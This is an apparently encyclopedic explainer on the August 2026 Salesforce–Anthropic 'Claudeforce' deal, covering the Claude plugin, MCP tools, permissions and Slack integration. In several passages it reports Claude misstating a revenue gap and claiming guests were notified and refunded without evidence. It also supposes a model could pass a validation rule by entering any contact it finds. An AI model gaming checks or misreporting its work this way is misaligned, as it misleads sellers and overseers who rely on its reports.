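# Claudeforce, the Salesforce and Anthropic deal of August 2026

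## What Salesforce and Anthropic announced on 26 August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customers, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced a partnership called Claudeforce. It lets salespeople use their Salesforce records from inside Claude and makes Claude the default model in several Salesforce products, including the workplace messaging app Slack. As TechInformed noted, the name refers to the whole partnership, whose first product is a plugin called Salesforce in Claude.

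Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's records of its customers, contacts, deals and past dealings. In many companies the CRM is the system of record for sales, meaning the database that everyone treats as authoritative when records conflict. Companies rent the CRM over the internet as software as a service (SaaS), usually for a fee per user, and each paid user licence is called a seat. If a salesperson can do most of the day's work by typing requests to Claude, it is unclear how many seats the employer will keep renting. The fear that AI will ruin software companies is nicknamed the SaaSpocalypse. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called that story "such nonsense" on the day of the deal, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal*.

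Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its main product is the Claude family of language models. A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. For example, it might look up an account, read the latest messages about it, draft a change to the record and save the change. A skill is a set of written instructions for the model on how to do one kind of task, such as preparing for a customer call. A plugin packages skills with the connections they need, so nobody has to assemble them by hand.

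The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI models use outside tools and data. Salesforce (2025) compared it to USB, which gave computers one standard way to connect to devices. An MCP server is a service that offers a particular system's data and actions to a model through MCP.

### The four parts and where each stood

In the press release, Salesforce (2026) divided the partnership into four parts. They were at quite different stages that day.

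| Part | What it consists of | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce inside Claude | The Salesforce in Claude plugin, with 37 sales skills | Pilot with selected customers; open beta planned for September |
| Claude inside Salesforce | Claude as a model in Agentforce, Salesforce's product line for building and running AI agents | Live; the default in two products, available in others |
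| Claude in Slack | Claude behind Slackbot, Claude Tag and coding agents in Slack | The default model for Slack |
| Each company as the other's customer | Anthropic runs on Salesforce and Slack; Salesforce's engineers use Claude Code | In use; wider access for Salesforce staff planned |

Salesforce published the release at 13:05 Pacific time on Wednesday 26 August, a few hours before it was due to report its quarterly earnings. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026), a report for the technology outlet VentureBeat, gives the day of the announcement as Tuesday instead.

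**Salesforce inside Claude.** The plugin was the new product. Its skills cover the ordinary work of an account executive, and Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026) page names fifteen of the 37. Some are daily or weekly routines: a daily briefing, a review of the pipeline (the deals a seller is still working on) and a narrative to go with the sales forecast. Others concern a single deal, such as mapping the people who have a say in it, planning how to close it or answering a customer's objection. Others log activities, summarise call transcripts and check records for errors.

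Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, gave Nuñez an example of what the plugin replaces. A seller deciding which deals to work on in the morning would open the list of opportunities, click into each one, read its history and try to keep it all in mind. Stokes said this took "like 10,000 clicks" and that Claude does it in about 30 seconds. Both figures are sales claims rather than measurements, but the example shows the kind of work the companies have in mind, which is mostly reading and synthesis, with some writing back to the database.

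Salesforce said that an administrator connects the plugin once for the whole sales team, and that every action runs through Salesforce so that the customer's business rules still apply. When a seller first uses the plugin, Claude reads data from Salesforce, Slack and any other connected system and generates a dashboard of that seller's accounts and deals.

**Claude inside Salesforce.** According to Salesforce, Claude is the default model in Agentforce Vibes, a coding tool, and in Agentforce Coworker, an assistant inside the Salesforce screens. Salesforce calls it "a reasoning model" in the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which plans an agent's steps, so there may be others. Claude is also available in Agent Builder, where customers make their own agents. Both The Next Web and Apex Hours' *Claudeforce Explained* (2026), a guide for Salesforce administrators, reported all of this as already live. Some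 coverage overstated Claude's role, including the subheading of The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products*, which described it as the default reasoning model across Agentforce.

**Claude in Slack.** Claude became the default model for Slack, which Salesforce owns, and powers Slackbot, the app's built-in assistant. People can also call Claude into a shared conversation through Claude Tag. Anthropic is a founding partner for Slack Code, where coding agents work in channels that the whole team can watch. Those channels also take agents from GitHub, Cognition and Vercel, according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce ’26 Live* (2026).

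**Each company is the other's customer.** Salesforce is Anthropic's "preferred CRM", and Anthropic's staff work together mainly in Slack. Anthropic also uses Salesforce's add-ons for security, backup and testing. Claude is the default model for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across Salesforce's engineering organisation. Salesforce also promised to extend Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, the version of the assistant for large organisations, to all its developers and office workers, but gave no date.

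PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers* (2026) complained of "an unusual amount of ambiguity" about who could use what. The complaint is fair, because Salesforce's availability notes cover only the plugin and the skills due to follow it. Customers had to infer the status of everything else from verb tenses. The product page added to the confusion by listing sales among twelve areas marked "coming soon", even though a sales plugin was already in pilot. The other areas included customer service, marketing, field service and the analytics tool Tableau.

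### The path to the deal, 2023 to 2026

Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm, first met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in January 2023. Anthropic had by then distributed early versions of Claude through Slack, so the companies had a product connection before Salesforce invested. Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Anthropic!* (2023) announced the investment on 23 May 2023. It was among the first from a $250 million generative AI fund that Salesforce had launched that March. Anthropic reported that the round raised $450 million and was led by Spark Capital, with Google among the other investors. Salesforce has invested in every later round up to February 2026, according to Salesforce Ventures' *Behind the Investment* (2026).

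Joint work on products came later. The Letter Two's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026) dates the partnership to 2024, but most of the terms Claudeforce builds on date from October 2025. Early that month, the companies connected Claude and Slack in both directions. Salesforce also opened a beta of its hosted MCP servers, which let customers connect AI agents of their choice to their Salesforce data without running the servers themselves. On 14 October, Salesforce (2025) and Anthropic announced an "expansion" of their partnership, which made Claude a preferred model in Agentforce for regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

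Much of the August 2026 release was already in the October 2025 one. By then Salesforce was rolling out Claude Code to its engineers, Anthropic was a customer of Slack and Agentforce Sales, and Claude ran through Amazon's Bedrock service inside what Salesforce calls its trust boundary, the protected environment in which it handles customer data. In 2026 Salesforce repeated its claim that Anthropic was the first model provider "fully integrated" within that boundary. Agentforce with Claude was open only to "select customers" in October 2025, but ten months later Claude was the default in two Agentforce products and in Slack. The 2026 release also covered bringing Salesforce's platform into Claude, which Anthropic had described in October 2025 as still under development.

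That idea developed in stages during 2026. In late January, The Letter Two reported that people could use Slack from within Claude and that Salesforce was introducing a connection for Agentforce and for its data and commerce products. Salesforce (2026) published its own post about this on 2 February. Users could now start a draft in Claude with context from Slack, edit it, and send it to a Slack channel for discussion.

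In the spring, Salesforce released Headless 360, a programme that lets software agents use its platform without going through its screens. In software engineering, a "headless" program runs without a display. Headless 360 consists of MCP servers, command-line tools and programming interfaces (APIs) through which an agent can reach a customer's data, workflows and rules. The exact month of release is uncertain. Nuñez says it was March, at Salesforce's developer conference, while Apex Hours says it was April.

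The beta date of the MCP servers is also unclear. Apex Hours reports that they entered beta in July 2026, nine months after Salesforce announced a beta of its hosted servers. These are most likely two different releases. Anthropic's *Salesforce* page, which describes the general connector between the two systems, lists a "Headless 360 MCP Server" as a beta service, and this may well be the July release. The general connector gives Claude access to Salesforce, and the plugin adds the sales skills.

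The remaining parts of Claudeforce were Claude Tag and Slack Code. Salesforce listed these two and Claude in Agentforce as what the companies had built together over the past year, with Slack Code the most recent. Claudeforce put all three under one name and added the plugin.

In the August release, Salesforce said the plugin ran on AIforce, its name for the layer that brings its data, workflows and rules to any AI agent, but on the product page it credited Headless 360. It then "unveiled" AIforce on 15 September at its annual Dreamforce conference, three weeks after the plugin had gone to pilot customers. The two names clearly overlap, and for customers both refer in practice to MCP servers and other interfaces through which an outside agent can work with Salesforce.

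### How the plugin grew out of Anthropic's own habits

Stokes told Nuñez that customers began connecting Salesforce's MCP servers to various AI assistants soon after Headless 360 appeared, and that Claude became the favourite. But the setup was awkward, and an average salesperson was not going to do it. Every user had to know what an MCP server was, find the right one, connect it, and make sure that it respected their permissions.

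Salesforce took the problem to Anthropic and learned that Anthropic's staff had already worked around it. Stokes recalled them saying that they used Salesforce's software "pretty much exclusively through Claude", with their own skills and MCP servers. The two companies then turned that internal set-up into a plugin for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop application for office work. Cowork is available on all paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. The product's main addition to the home-made version is a central connection, which an administrator sets up once so that employees no longer have to do it individually.

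On its own site, Salesforce gives a slightly different account, in which the plugin began with salespeople at both companies who connected servers, wrote skills and managed logins by hand, one user at a time. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Salesforce, which has an interest in presenting the product as something users had already invented. Still, the core of the story has some earlier support. In the October 2025 release, well before there was a plugin to promote, Salesforce described Anthropic's sales team using Claude in Slack to summarise threads and guide its salespeople.

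The product's origin matters for judging how well it will work at other companies. Anthropic's sellers are unusually comfortable with Claude, work at a young company, and had colleagues who could write skills for them. A manufacturer with fifteen years of inconsistent CRM records is a different sort of customer. A pilot is supposed to show how much such differences matter, but neither company named any pilot customers in the announcement or gave their number. The only user quoted on the product page was Salesforce's chief revenue officer, Alexa Vignone, who said that sellers had never asked for access to new software so quickly.

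### The beta of 15 September and the months after

Anthropic released the plugin in beta on schedule on 15 September 2026, the opening day of Dreamforce, and described it in *Salesforce in Claude*. It still had 37 skills. With their existing Salesforce permissions, sellers could use it to research companies, prepare for calls, review their pipeline and draft CRM updates.

Between August and September, the description of how Claude changes records became more cautious, or at least more specific. Salesforce had first advertised a plugin that would "automate pipeline updates", but Anthropic later wrote that Claude does the administrative work and updates Salesforce "once the seller approves". Salesforce says on its product page that customers control how much autonomy Claude has when it writes to their records, which allows for something in between. These could all describe the same software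 under different settings, so a buyer would want to know which setting is the default.

Nuñez reported that more skills, covering other business functions, would start to arrive in the third quarter, but the companies should be held to the date in the press release, "late 2026". As of early December 2026, with a few weeks of the year left, neither company appears to have announced any skills beyond the original 37, a move from beta to general release, or a change in the terms.

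### What the companies did not publish

Both chief executives promoted the agreement in person, but the companies disclosed few of its terms. They did not say how long it runs or what would end it. They also published no price, as The Next Web pointed out, and Salesforce warned at the end of its release that pricing and packaging may change. They did not disclose what they pay each other, though The Next Web reported that Salesforce expected to spend about $300 million on Claude in 2026 and held a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

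Information about price comes from interviews and analysts. Customers need two contracts, one with Salesforce to access the data and one with Anthropic to use Claude. "You can't buy this on one piece of paper at the moment," Stokes told Nuñez. The research firm Forrester made the same point in *Claudeforce The AI Interface Salesforce Never Built* and warned prospective buyers to expect "mystery costs" from both suppliers, because heavy use by salespeople could raise either bill.

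The companies did not mention exclusivity, and their behaviour suggests there is none, at least on Salesforce's side. The strongest words in the release are "default" and "preferred", which both imply that alternatives exist. At Dreamforce, on the day the Claude plugin entered beta, Salesforce introduced Koa, its own reasoning model for CRM work, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. That week it also announced expanded partnerships with Amazon and Google, and one with OpenAI for government customers. An unpublished clause could still restrict something narrower, such as who may offer a jointly built sales plugin.

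Salesforce can depend heavily on Anthropic even if no contract forbids it to leave. The Next Web reported that some Salesforce employees had already raised this issue about Claude Tag. Salesforce has made Anthropic's model the default in its messaging app and in two of its agent products, and has turned its sales software into a feature of Anthropic's application. Without knowing the agreement's length or exit terms, outsiders can't tell how well Salesforce has protected itself if the relationship breaks down.

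## How a request in Claude reads or changes a Salesforce record

When a seller asks about a deal, Claude has to fetch the record from Salesforce because it doesn't hold a copy of the company's sales records. Any change must be written back to Salesforce to take effect. Claude follows the instructions in a skill to do the job and reaches the data through an MCP server.

Suppose a seller types "review my pipeline" in Claude Cowork. Claude compares the request with short descriptions of its installed skills, chooses pipeline-review and reads that skill's full instructions, which list the records to look up, for instance the seller's open deals and the latest activity on each. Claude sends a request for those records to the MCP server, which passes it to the company's Salesforce system. Salesforce checks that this seller may see the records, runs the query and returns the results. Claude may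 send several more requests before it writes the review.

A change to a record follows the same steps, but pauses for the seller's approval if the settings require it. Salesforce's *MCP Solutions for Headless Development* lists the steps in the same order: the AI application connects to the server, the server processes the request on the platform, and the application shows the result. It omits the skill because a connection also works without one.

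Claude turns a user's words into a request, which Salesforce's software carries out or refuses. Two sellers who type the same words may get different queries, because a language model's output varies. Salesforce returns the same rows whenever the same user runs the same query on the same records, so most of the uncertainty comes from Claude.

### What a skill adds to a bare connection

Without any skill, Claude could still fetch every open deal, but it would have to decide what makes a deal look unhealthy, such as two weeks without contact or a closing date that has slipped twice. Its definition might change by the following Monday or differ in a colleague's session. A skill settles these choices in advance, so a team's pipeline reviews depend less on who typed the request. Apex Hours gives the example of two overlapping fields in the database, where the skill specifies which one Claude should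 trust.

Salesforce's product page shows groups of skills arranged around a file called skill.md. One skill, pipeline-review, covers all of a seller's deals at once. Salesforce promises that its group of skills will produce an action plan with what moved overnight, what is at risk and what to do first. Another skill, close-plan, covers a single deal and belongs to a group that draws on the calls, emails and stage changes on the record. A third, sfdc-hygiene-check, concerns the records themselves ("sfdc" is a common abbreviation for Salesforce). The page doesn't explain it further, but a useful check of this kind would look for closing dates in the past, deals with no next step and duplicate contacts.

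Anthropic also has a separate Sales plugin that is not tied to Salesforce and has its own pipeline-review command. According to Anthropic, the command analyses pipeline health, flags risks such as stale deals and produces a weekly action plan. It can work without a CRM, using web searches and whatever the user supplies. The Salesforce version probably does much the same, but with live records and some guidance on Salesforce's own fields.

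In the August press release, Salesforce said the 37 skills were more than "generic CRM prompts wrapped around an API". PPC Land noted that the release contained no evidence for this. A fair test would be to review the same deals twice, once with the Salesforce pipeline review skill and once with a generic prompt.

Skills are advice to a language model, which limits how far a company can rely on them. Claude will usually follow a skill's instruction never to advance a deal without a named buyer, but it may occasionally not. If the company writes the same condition into Salesforce as a validation rule, Salesforce rejects any change that breaks it, no matter who or what sends it. A prebuilt skill also can't contain facts its writers didn't know, such as that one company's "region" field has been unreliable since a merger, so someone at the company has to supply them.

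### The four tools of the Headless 360 server

The Headless 360 MCP server provides access to a library of operations, each of which does one thing in Salesforce, such as creating a user or updating a record. Claude can reach these operations only through four tools, and Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)* specifies what a model can send to each tool.

| Tool | What Claude sends | What comes back |
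|---|---|---|
| `discover` | `query`, a description of the task in ordinary words. Optional: `limit` (1 to 50 results, 10 by default), `domain` (such as commerce or service) and `resultType` | A ranked list of operations that might fit |
| `describe` | `id`, the identifier of one operation | Its specification: APIs, parameters, dependencies and the order of steps |
| `dispatch` | `url` and `method` (GET, POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE). Optional: `headers`, `queryParams` and `body` | The outcome of running the operation |
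| `dispatch_readonly` | `url` and `method`, which must be GET. Optional: `headers` and `queryParams` | The data requested |

The methods are the standard HTTP methods. GET reads data, POST usually creates it, PATCH changes part of it, PUT replaces it and DELETE removes it. Because `dispatch_readonly` accepts only GET, a company can let Claude use that tool freely and require approval for `dispatch`.

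The `discover` search matches on both keywords and meaning, so "let a new colleague log in" should find the operation for creating a user. The optional `resultType` field limits the search to either single operations or multi-step Setup Operation Recipes, as Salesforce calls them. Claude can use `describe` to check that the search found the right operation or recipe before running it.

Salesforce recommends using the tools in this order, but the published formats don't enforce it. A `dispatch` call needs only an address and a method, and has no field to show that Claude looked up the operation first. A model that remembers a common Salesforce address from its training could skip the search, which saves time if the address is right. A wrong address usually returns an error, but if it is valid for a different operation, that operation would run.

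Salesforce's July blog post about the server describes a case in which the order of steps matters. A user asks for an integration that sends events to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, whenever an account record changes. Claude uses `discover` to find three relevant capabilities: Change Data Capture, which reports changes to records; a named credential, which stores the login for the outside system; and an event relay, which passes the events on. Claude learns from `describe` that the credential has to exist before the relay. It then uses `dispatch` to make the calls in that order, doing what a person would have done by clicking through three setup screens.

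### Why there are four tools and not thousands

MCP servers usually give every function its own tool. The model receives a description of every tool at the start, and those descriptions take up space in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Salesforce has thousands of features, and it said in the same post that a model given thousands of tool descriptions could use a great deal of context, tokens and time before doing anything.

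The four published formats come to about 2,300 characters without spacing, or about 3,000 with names and short descriptions. At roughly four characters per token, that is 750 tokens, or about 200 per tool. If Salesforce offered 4,000 separate tools of that size, their descriptions would take up about 800,000 tokens, filling four-fifths of a million-token context window before the seller typed a request.

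With the four-tool design, the descriptions take about 800 tokens. If `discover` returns ten candidates of 50 tokens each and `describe` returns a specification of 1,000 tokens, finding one operation takes about 2,300 tokens in total, roughly 350 times fewer than loading 4,000 tools. A request that needs three operations, like the AWS integration, would take about 5,300. On these assumptions, searching for one operation uses fewer tokens than loading every tool once the library has more than about a dozen operations.

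The true saving could be much smaller. Some AI applications already load tool descriptions only when they need them, and caching makes repeated text cheaper to process. The length of the specification is also the least certain figure in the estimate, since a complicated operation could need several thousand tokens. But there is certainly some saving for a library of this size, and the four descriptions stay the same length however many operations Salesforce adds.

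Salesforce used a similar design for Data 360, its product for combining customer data from many systems. That server has three tools, which search for an operation, fetch an example of the data it requires, and execute it. Salesforce (2026) cited better accuracy, as well as the saving in context, as a reason for the design. This is plausible, because a model choosing among ten relevant candidates has fewer chances to pick a bad one than a model choosing among thousands. However, the design adds two calls before the operation runs, and it can also fail if the search doesn't return the right operation.

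### A worked example: the validation rule says no

The following example is invented, including the company, the names and the operation identifier. The fields of each call are the documented ones.

A seller's pipeline review has flagged a deal with Hartwell Foods, which is still at the "Proposal" stage although the customer has asked for contract terms. The seller types: "Move Hartwell to Negotiation." The seller's employer has a validation rule in Salesforce that no deal may enter Negotiation until somebody has filled in the economic buyer, the person at the customer who can approve the spending. In Salesforce's formula language the rule might read:

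`AND(ISPICKVAL(StageName, "Negotiation"), ISBLANK(Economic_Buyer__c))`

When the formula is true, Salesforce does not save the record. The pipeline review already gave Claude the instructions for querying records, so it has to look up only how to update one. In the table, the dots stand for the address of the company's Salesforce system and for the rest of each record's identifier.

| Call | Tool | Fields | Result |
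|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `discover` | `query`: "update the stage of an opportunity"; `limit`: 5; `resultType`: "endpoint" | Five candidates, with "update a record" at the top |
| 2 | `describe` | `id`: "platform.records.updateRecord" | Use PATCH, with the record's identifier in the address and the changed fields in the body |
| 3 | `dispatch_readonly` | `method`: GET; `url`: …/query; `queryParams`: `q` = "SELECT Id, Name, StageName FROM Opportunity WHERE Name LIKE 'Hartwell%' AND IsClosed = false" | Two open deals: a new warehouse contract at Proposal and a renewal at Qualification |
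| 4 | `dispatch` | `method`: PATCH; `url`: …/sobjects/Opportunity/006…A1; `body`: {"StageName": "Negotiation"} | Refused: "Add the economic buyer before moving to Negotiation." |
| 5 | `dispatch_readonly` | `method`: GET; `url`: …/query; `queryParams`: `q` = "SELECT Id, Name FROM Contact WHERE Name = 'Maria Olsen' AND Account.Name = 'Hartwell Foods'" | One matching contact |
| 6 | `dispatch` | `method`: PATCH; `url`: …/sobjects/Opportunity/006…A1; `body`: {"StageName": "Negotiation", "Economic_Buyer__c": "003…B7"} | Accepted |
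| 7 | `dispatch_readonly` | `method`: GET; `url`: …/sobjects/Opportunity/006…A1 | The saved record |

After call 3, Claude asks the seller which of the two Hartwell deals to move, and the seller confirms that it is the warehouse contract. After call 4, Claude reports the refusal and asks for the buyer's name, which is Maria Olsen.

The refusal is an ordinary Salesforce error. Salesforce's standard programming interface returns it with the code `FIELD_CUSTOM_VALIDATION_EXCEPTION` and the message the administrator wrote when creating the rule. Salesforce describes the results of `dispatch` only in prose, so the example assumes that the server passes this message on unchanged. Claude can work out what to ask for from a message like "Add the economic buyer", but neither Claude nor the seller can tell what to fix from "Error 14: see sales ops".

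The last call reads the record again because Salesforce's standard interface returns no copy of it after a successful update. Automations may also have changed other fields in the meantime, such as the probability of winning the deal, so Claude can't reliably report the record's final state without this call.

Claude could, in principle, have avoided the refusal by learning about the rule beforehand. Salesforce (2026) said in its August announcement on expanding Headless 360 that the server is "metadata-aware", so that agents understand a company's workflows and validation rules as well as the addresses they can call. However, the server's documentation does not list a customer's own validation rules among what `describe` returns. Claude might be able to look up the rule separately, but it is safer to expect that it will often discover a rule by breaking it.

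The example also shows how little a validation rule can check. This one tests only whether the buyer field is empty, so it would accept any contact in the system. A model could complete the task by entering the first contact it found at Hartwell Foods, and Salesforce would save the record. People also do this when a form won't let them continue. PPC Land similarly pointed out that if Salesforce enforces the customer's existing rules, the whole design depends heavily on how carefully the customer wrote them.

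### What a change sets off, and where the chain can break

Salesforce handles a change made through `dispatch` like any other. According to Apex Hours, the change sets off the company's validation rules, its flows (automations that administrators build without writing code) and its Apex triggers (custom code that runs when a record changes). Moving the Hartwell deal could therefore send an email to the legal department or create a task for a manager. The seller may not know about these automations, and Claude may not have information about them either.

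Salesforce's usual limits apply too. Because many customers share its servers, Salesforce caps the processor time each transaction can use. Apex Hours warns that an agent updating 200 opportunities in bulk will hit the same limits as a conventional mass import. If Claude updates the opportunities one at a time, each change gets its own allowance of processor time, but the job takes 200 calls. If the job stops because call 140 fails, the first 139 opportunities will already have changed.

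Two transcripts show how the chain behaves in practice. They come from *Connect Claude with Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers* (Ozil, 2026), in which Philippe Ozil connected Claude to the records of a fictitious resort. He used an older server called sobject-all, which handles records, and a custom server built around one flow. Ozil works at Salesforce and was demonstrating the product, so these are presumably runs he was happy to show.

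In one run, Ozil asked for a report of daily bookings. This simple request took four calls. Claude's first query didn't return what it needed, so without help it made two more calls to find the correct name for the booking records and then queried again.

In the other run, Claude cancelled bookings because of jellyfish. Ozil asked to see the list before Claude did anything. Claude found 12 bookings for 25 guests, waited for confirmation and then called the cancellation flow 12 times. For real use, Ozil recommends a flow that handles cancellations in bulk.

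The blog post does not examine Claude's written answers in these runs closely enough. In the booking report, Claude wrote that revenue on 14 May was about 18% below the average of the other days. The figures in its own table put it almost 22% below. The 18% is the gap from the average of all five days, including 14 May. After the cancellations, Claude wrote that all 25 guests had been notified and would be refunded. The flow may do both, but the transcript shows only that it ran 12 times. A seller could read a wrong number or an unsupported assurance even if every database call were correct, and no validation rule can catch that.

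Mistakes can also happen earlier. Claude may choose the wrong skill, since Anthropic's skills activate automatically when they seem relevant, and a user who installs both sales plugins has two different pipeline reviews with the same name. Claude may also choose the wrong operation, especially when two do similar things. For example, the Headless 360 server can either freeze or deactivate a user account, and an administrator who asks Claude to "switch off" a colleague's access could mean either.

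The library may contain errors. An internal Salesforce tool, the Headless 360 Factory, finds features without an API and generates both the missing API and the instructions for agents. Salesforce's product teams review the results, but an inaccurate description they miss could mislead every model that finds it in a search.

Choosing the wrong record is probably the most common failure. Customers have several deals open at once, companies have similar names, and old CRM systems contain many duplicates. An update to the wrong Hartwell deal would pass every technical check if that deal also satisfied the rules. Only the seller knows which deal the request was about, so an approval request should show the record's full name and the old and new values, not just "Update opportunity?"

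### Dashboards that Claude makes on the spot

Claude can also present records as an interactive page. An ordinary Salesforce dashboard shows everyone with access the same reports and charts, which somebody designed in advance. Claude instead reads the data and writes a new page to display it, which PPC Land describes as generated at runtime rather than retrieved from a fixed template. In a demonstration that Apex Hours reported, Claude produced these pages as local HTML files with live data and controls that could call tools.

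Usefully, a seller can ask for a view nobody planned. One request might produce a table of deals with no recent activity, and the next might group the same deals by industry. In the press release, Benioff described the idea as "the UI is the AI" (UI means user interface). Salesforce wants to extend this well beyond sales dashboards. Kelly (2026), in *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*, reported that companies would be able to build their own interfaces from requests in ordinary language. In Slack, a feature called Slackforce Surfaces creates interactive views that a team can comment on and work in, according to Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce announces AIforce, unlocking the power of its platform using composable agents*.

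An advantage of a shared dashboard over pages Claude generates is that everyone in a meeting sees the same number. If two sellers each ask Claude for "my pipeline this quarter", one page might include renewals and the other leave them out, yet both would look equally finished. A skill can reduce these discrepancies by setting a single definition of pipeline. For figures that go to the board, a company should keep a saved report in Salesforce and have Claude read from it. A generated page can also go out of date if its connection to Salesforce lapses, so it should show when it last fetched its data.

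### Which server the released plugin uses

The released plugin almost certainly uses the Headless 360 server. Salesforce's product page names only Headless 360 in general, but Apex Hours identifies the specific server and its four tools. Anthropic's August connector page listed requests people could make with "Salesforce in Claude" directly below a notice that the Headless 360 MCP server was in beta. In late October, more than a month after the plugin's beta began, Anthropic still listed the Salesforce connector as a beta service with the same four tools. The plugin may also use other servers, since its first dashboard can include data from Slack and other connected systems.

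Salesforce's July blog post also confirms that the two beta dates belong to different releases. The older hosted servers, including the kind Ozil used, became generally available in April 2026, before the Headless 360 server entered beta. An administrator has to switch on the Headless 360 server, because standard servers are off by default, according to Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference*. Customers cannot change which tools the server offers.

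AIforce overlaps with Headless 360 and is harder to define. Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026) noted that Benioff gave little detail about it on the earnings call. According to Dotson's account of the September launch, it includes skills, dashboards, triggered workflows and ready-made interfaces as well as the connections. This suggests that Headless 360 provides the connections and that AIforce is the name for those connections plus the packaged products built on them.

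The server's abilities beyond administration are less clear than Salesforce's marketing suggests. In its July launch post, Salesforce counted roughly 100 "skills" (the documentation calls them operations) behind the server. Most were for administrators, and the examples were managing users, editing Apex triggers, building integrations and creating credentials. Salesforce said that thousands more were coming and that the beta would expand to cover business users' work.

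The documentation now also lists querying, creating and updating records, and managing orders in Salesforce's online shop software. It still describes the library at launch as "dozens of operations" and gives no newer total. The "more than 100 reusable Skills" in the August announcement belong to a separate public repository, and the roughly 40 skills in Salesforce's *Headless development with skills and a Claude Code plugin* (2026) are for programmers, so neither figure shows that the library has grown.

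Despite its small library, the server can read and update records, which covers most of what the named sales skills need, from call preparation to logging activities. More specialised work will have to wait for new operations or skills. For example, Salesforce still listed creating a price quote from a spoken request as "coming soon" on the Claudeforce page.

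## Permissions, data protection and what can go wrong

When a seller uses Salesforce in Claude, Claude works with that seller's own Salesforce permissions. Claude Tag, the version people call into a Slack channel, normally uses its own account, so everyone in the channel gets the same access through it. Both designs depend on the company setting permissions correctly, and permission checks can't prevent every failure.

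### Acting as the signed-in user

Claude can't use Salesforce's hosted MCP servers until a user signs in to Salesforce. After that, every call Claude makes runs with that user's permissions, which come in several layers. Object permissions determine whether the user can read, create, edit or delete a type of record, such as contacts. Field-level security hides or locks particular fields, such as the discount on a deal. Sharing rules determine which individual records the user can see, such as only the deals in one region.

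According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, a user who can't do something on Salesforce's screens can't do it through MCP either. Salesforce checks permissions on its own side after Claude sends the request, so no prompt can widen a user's access.

Salesforce's audit trail records the user for every action. The hosted servers don't accept service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. In a June post about securing the servers, Salesforce (2026) called sharing one such account across everyone's sessions an "anti-pattern". It also had no plans to let software connect without a person signing in.

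Salesforce records Claude's changes under the seller's name, so the seller is answerable, at least formally, if Claude enters the wrong closing date. Administrators can still tell Claude's changes from the seller's own edits because Salesforce labels MCP traffic in its logs. Salesforce recommends registering each AI product separately so that the logs also distinguish Claude from ChatGPT.

The logs cover operations, record types and times, but Salesforce does not say they include the conversation with Claude. A manager who finds a wrong date could trace it to a seller's MCP session, but would need the chat to learn whether the seller asked for that date or Claude made it up.

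### What the administrator's single connection settles

In the August press release, Salesforce promised that an administrator would connect the plugin "a single time", with "no per-user setup". That seems to conflict with the rule that each user has to sign in.

A system Anthropic introduced in June 2026 may explain it. *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an administrator authorises a connector once through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. Employees then receive the connector when they first log in, according to the groups they already belong to. Without this system, each employee has to connect a personal account before Claude can act for them. Neither company has confirmed that the Salesforce plugin uses the system, but it would fit both the promise and the rule.

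Administrators use the single connection to control who gets the plugin and what Claude may ask to do. They can start with one team by selecting only that team's role, according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*. For connectors that support it, they can also set each tool that writes or deletes to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", according to Anthropic's training material.

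By default, any user in the company's Salesforce system can connect through the registered application. Salesforce recommends limiting this to people with a particular permission set.

Companies using the connection still need to make sure each seller's existing permissions are appropriate, as TechInformed pointed out. Apex Hours called an audit before the pilot the most valuable preparation a company can make. Salesforce advertised "no re-auditing account by account", which is fair only in the sense that the plugin creates no new permissions to audit.

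### Claude Tag has its own account

In a Slack channel, Claude Tag connects to Salesforce through an integration user, Salesforce's term for an account that an administrator creates for software. Claude uses this account for every ordinary request in the channels where the connection is on, no matter who asks.

Descriptions of how Claude Tag logs in have conflicted. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Connect Salesforce* described the JWT bearer flow, in which an application proves its identity with a message signed with a private key. In August, Apex Hours described the client credentials flow, in which the application presents an identifier and a secret. Anthropic's documentation from early December also describes the client credentials flow, so that is the one to use. The difference matters to whoever sets up the connection, but Claude acts as the integration user under either flow.

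Anthropic had three reasons for giving Claude its own identity. When three engineers and a product manager are steering the same task in a channel, it isn't obvious whose permissions Claude should use. Claude also runs scheduled tasks after the person who requested them has logged off. And an administrator can end Claude's access everywhere that identity applies by revoking it, without going through dozens of personal accounts.

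The drawback is that people can get information through Claude that they couldn't open themselves. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* acknowledges this, calling it "unusual" but necessary for agents that work with whole teams. Salesforce told customers to avoid a similar design on its MCP servers. Claude Tag doesn't break any rule, because Salesforce supports the client credentials flow for other connections. But a customer who adopts all of Claudeforce will have both designs running on the same records.

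Suppose two colleagues, Priya and Tom, share a channel about Hartwell Foods, the invented customer from the earlier example. Priya manages the account. Tom works in marketing, and field-level security hides the value of deals from him. The administrator has let the integration user read every field on every deal. Priya and Tom both ask Claude what the Hartwell renewal is worth.

| Who asks | Salesforce in Claude | Claude Tag in the channel |
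|---|---|---|
| Priya | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Tom | No figure, because Salesforce withholds the field | $240,000 |

Salesforce's log would show the plugin requests under Priya's and Tom's names, and both Claude Tag requests under the integration user. An investigator would have to check the Slack thread or Anthropic's records to find out who made the Claude Tag requests.

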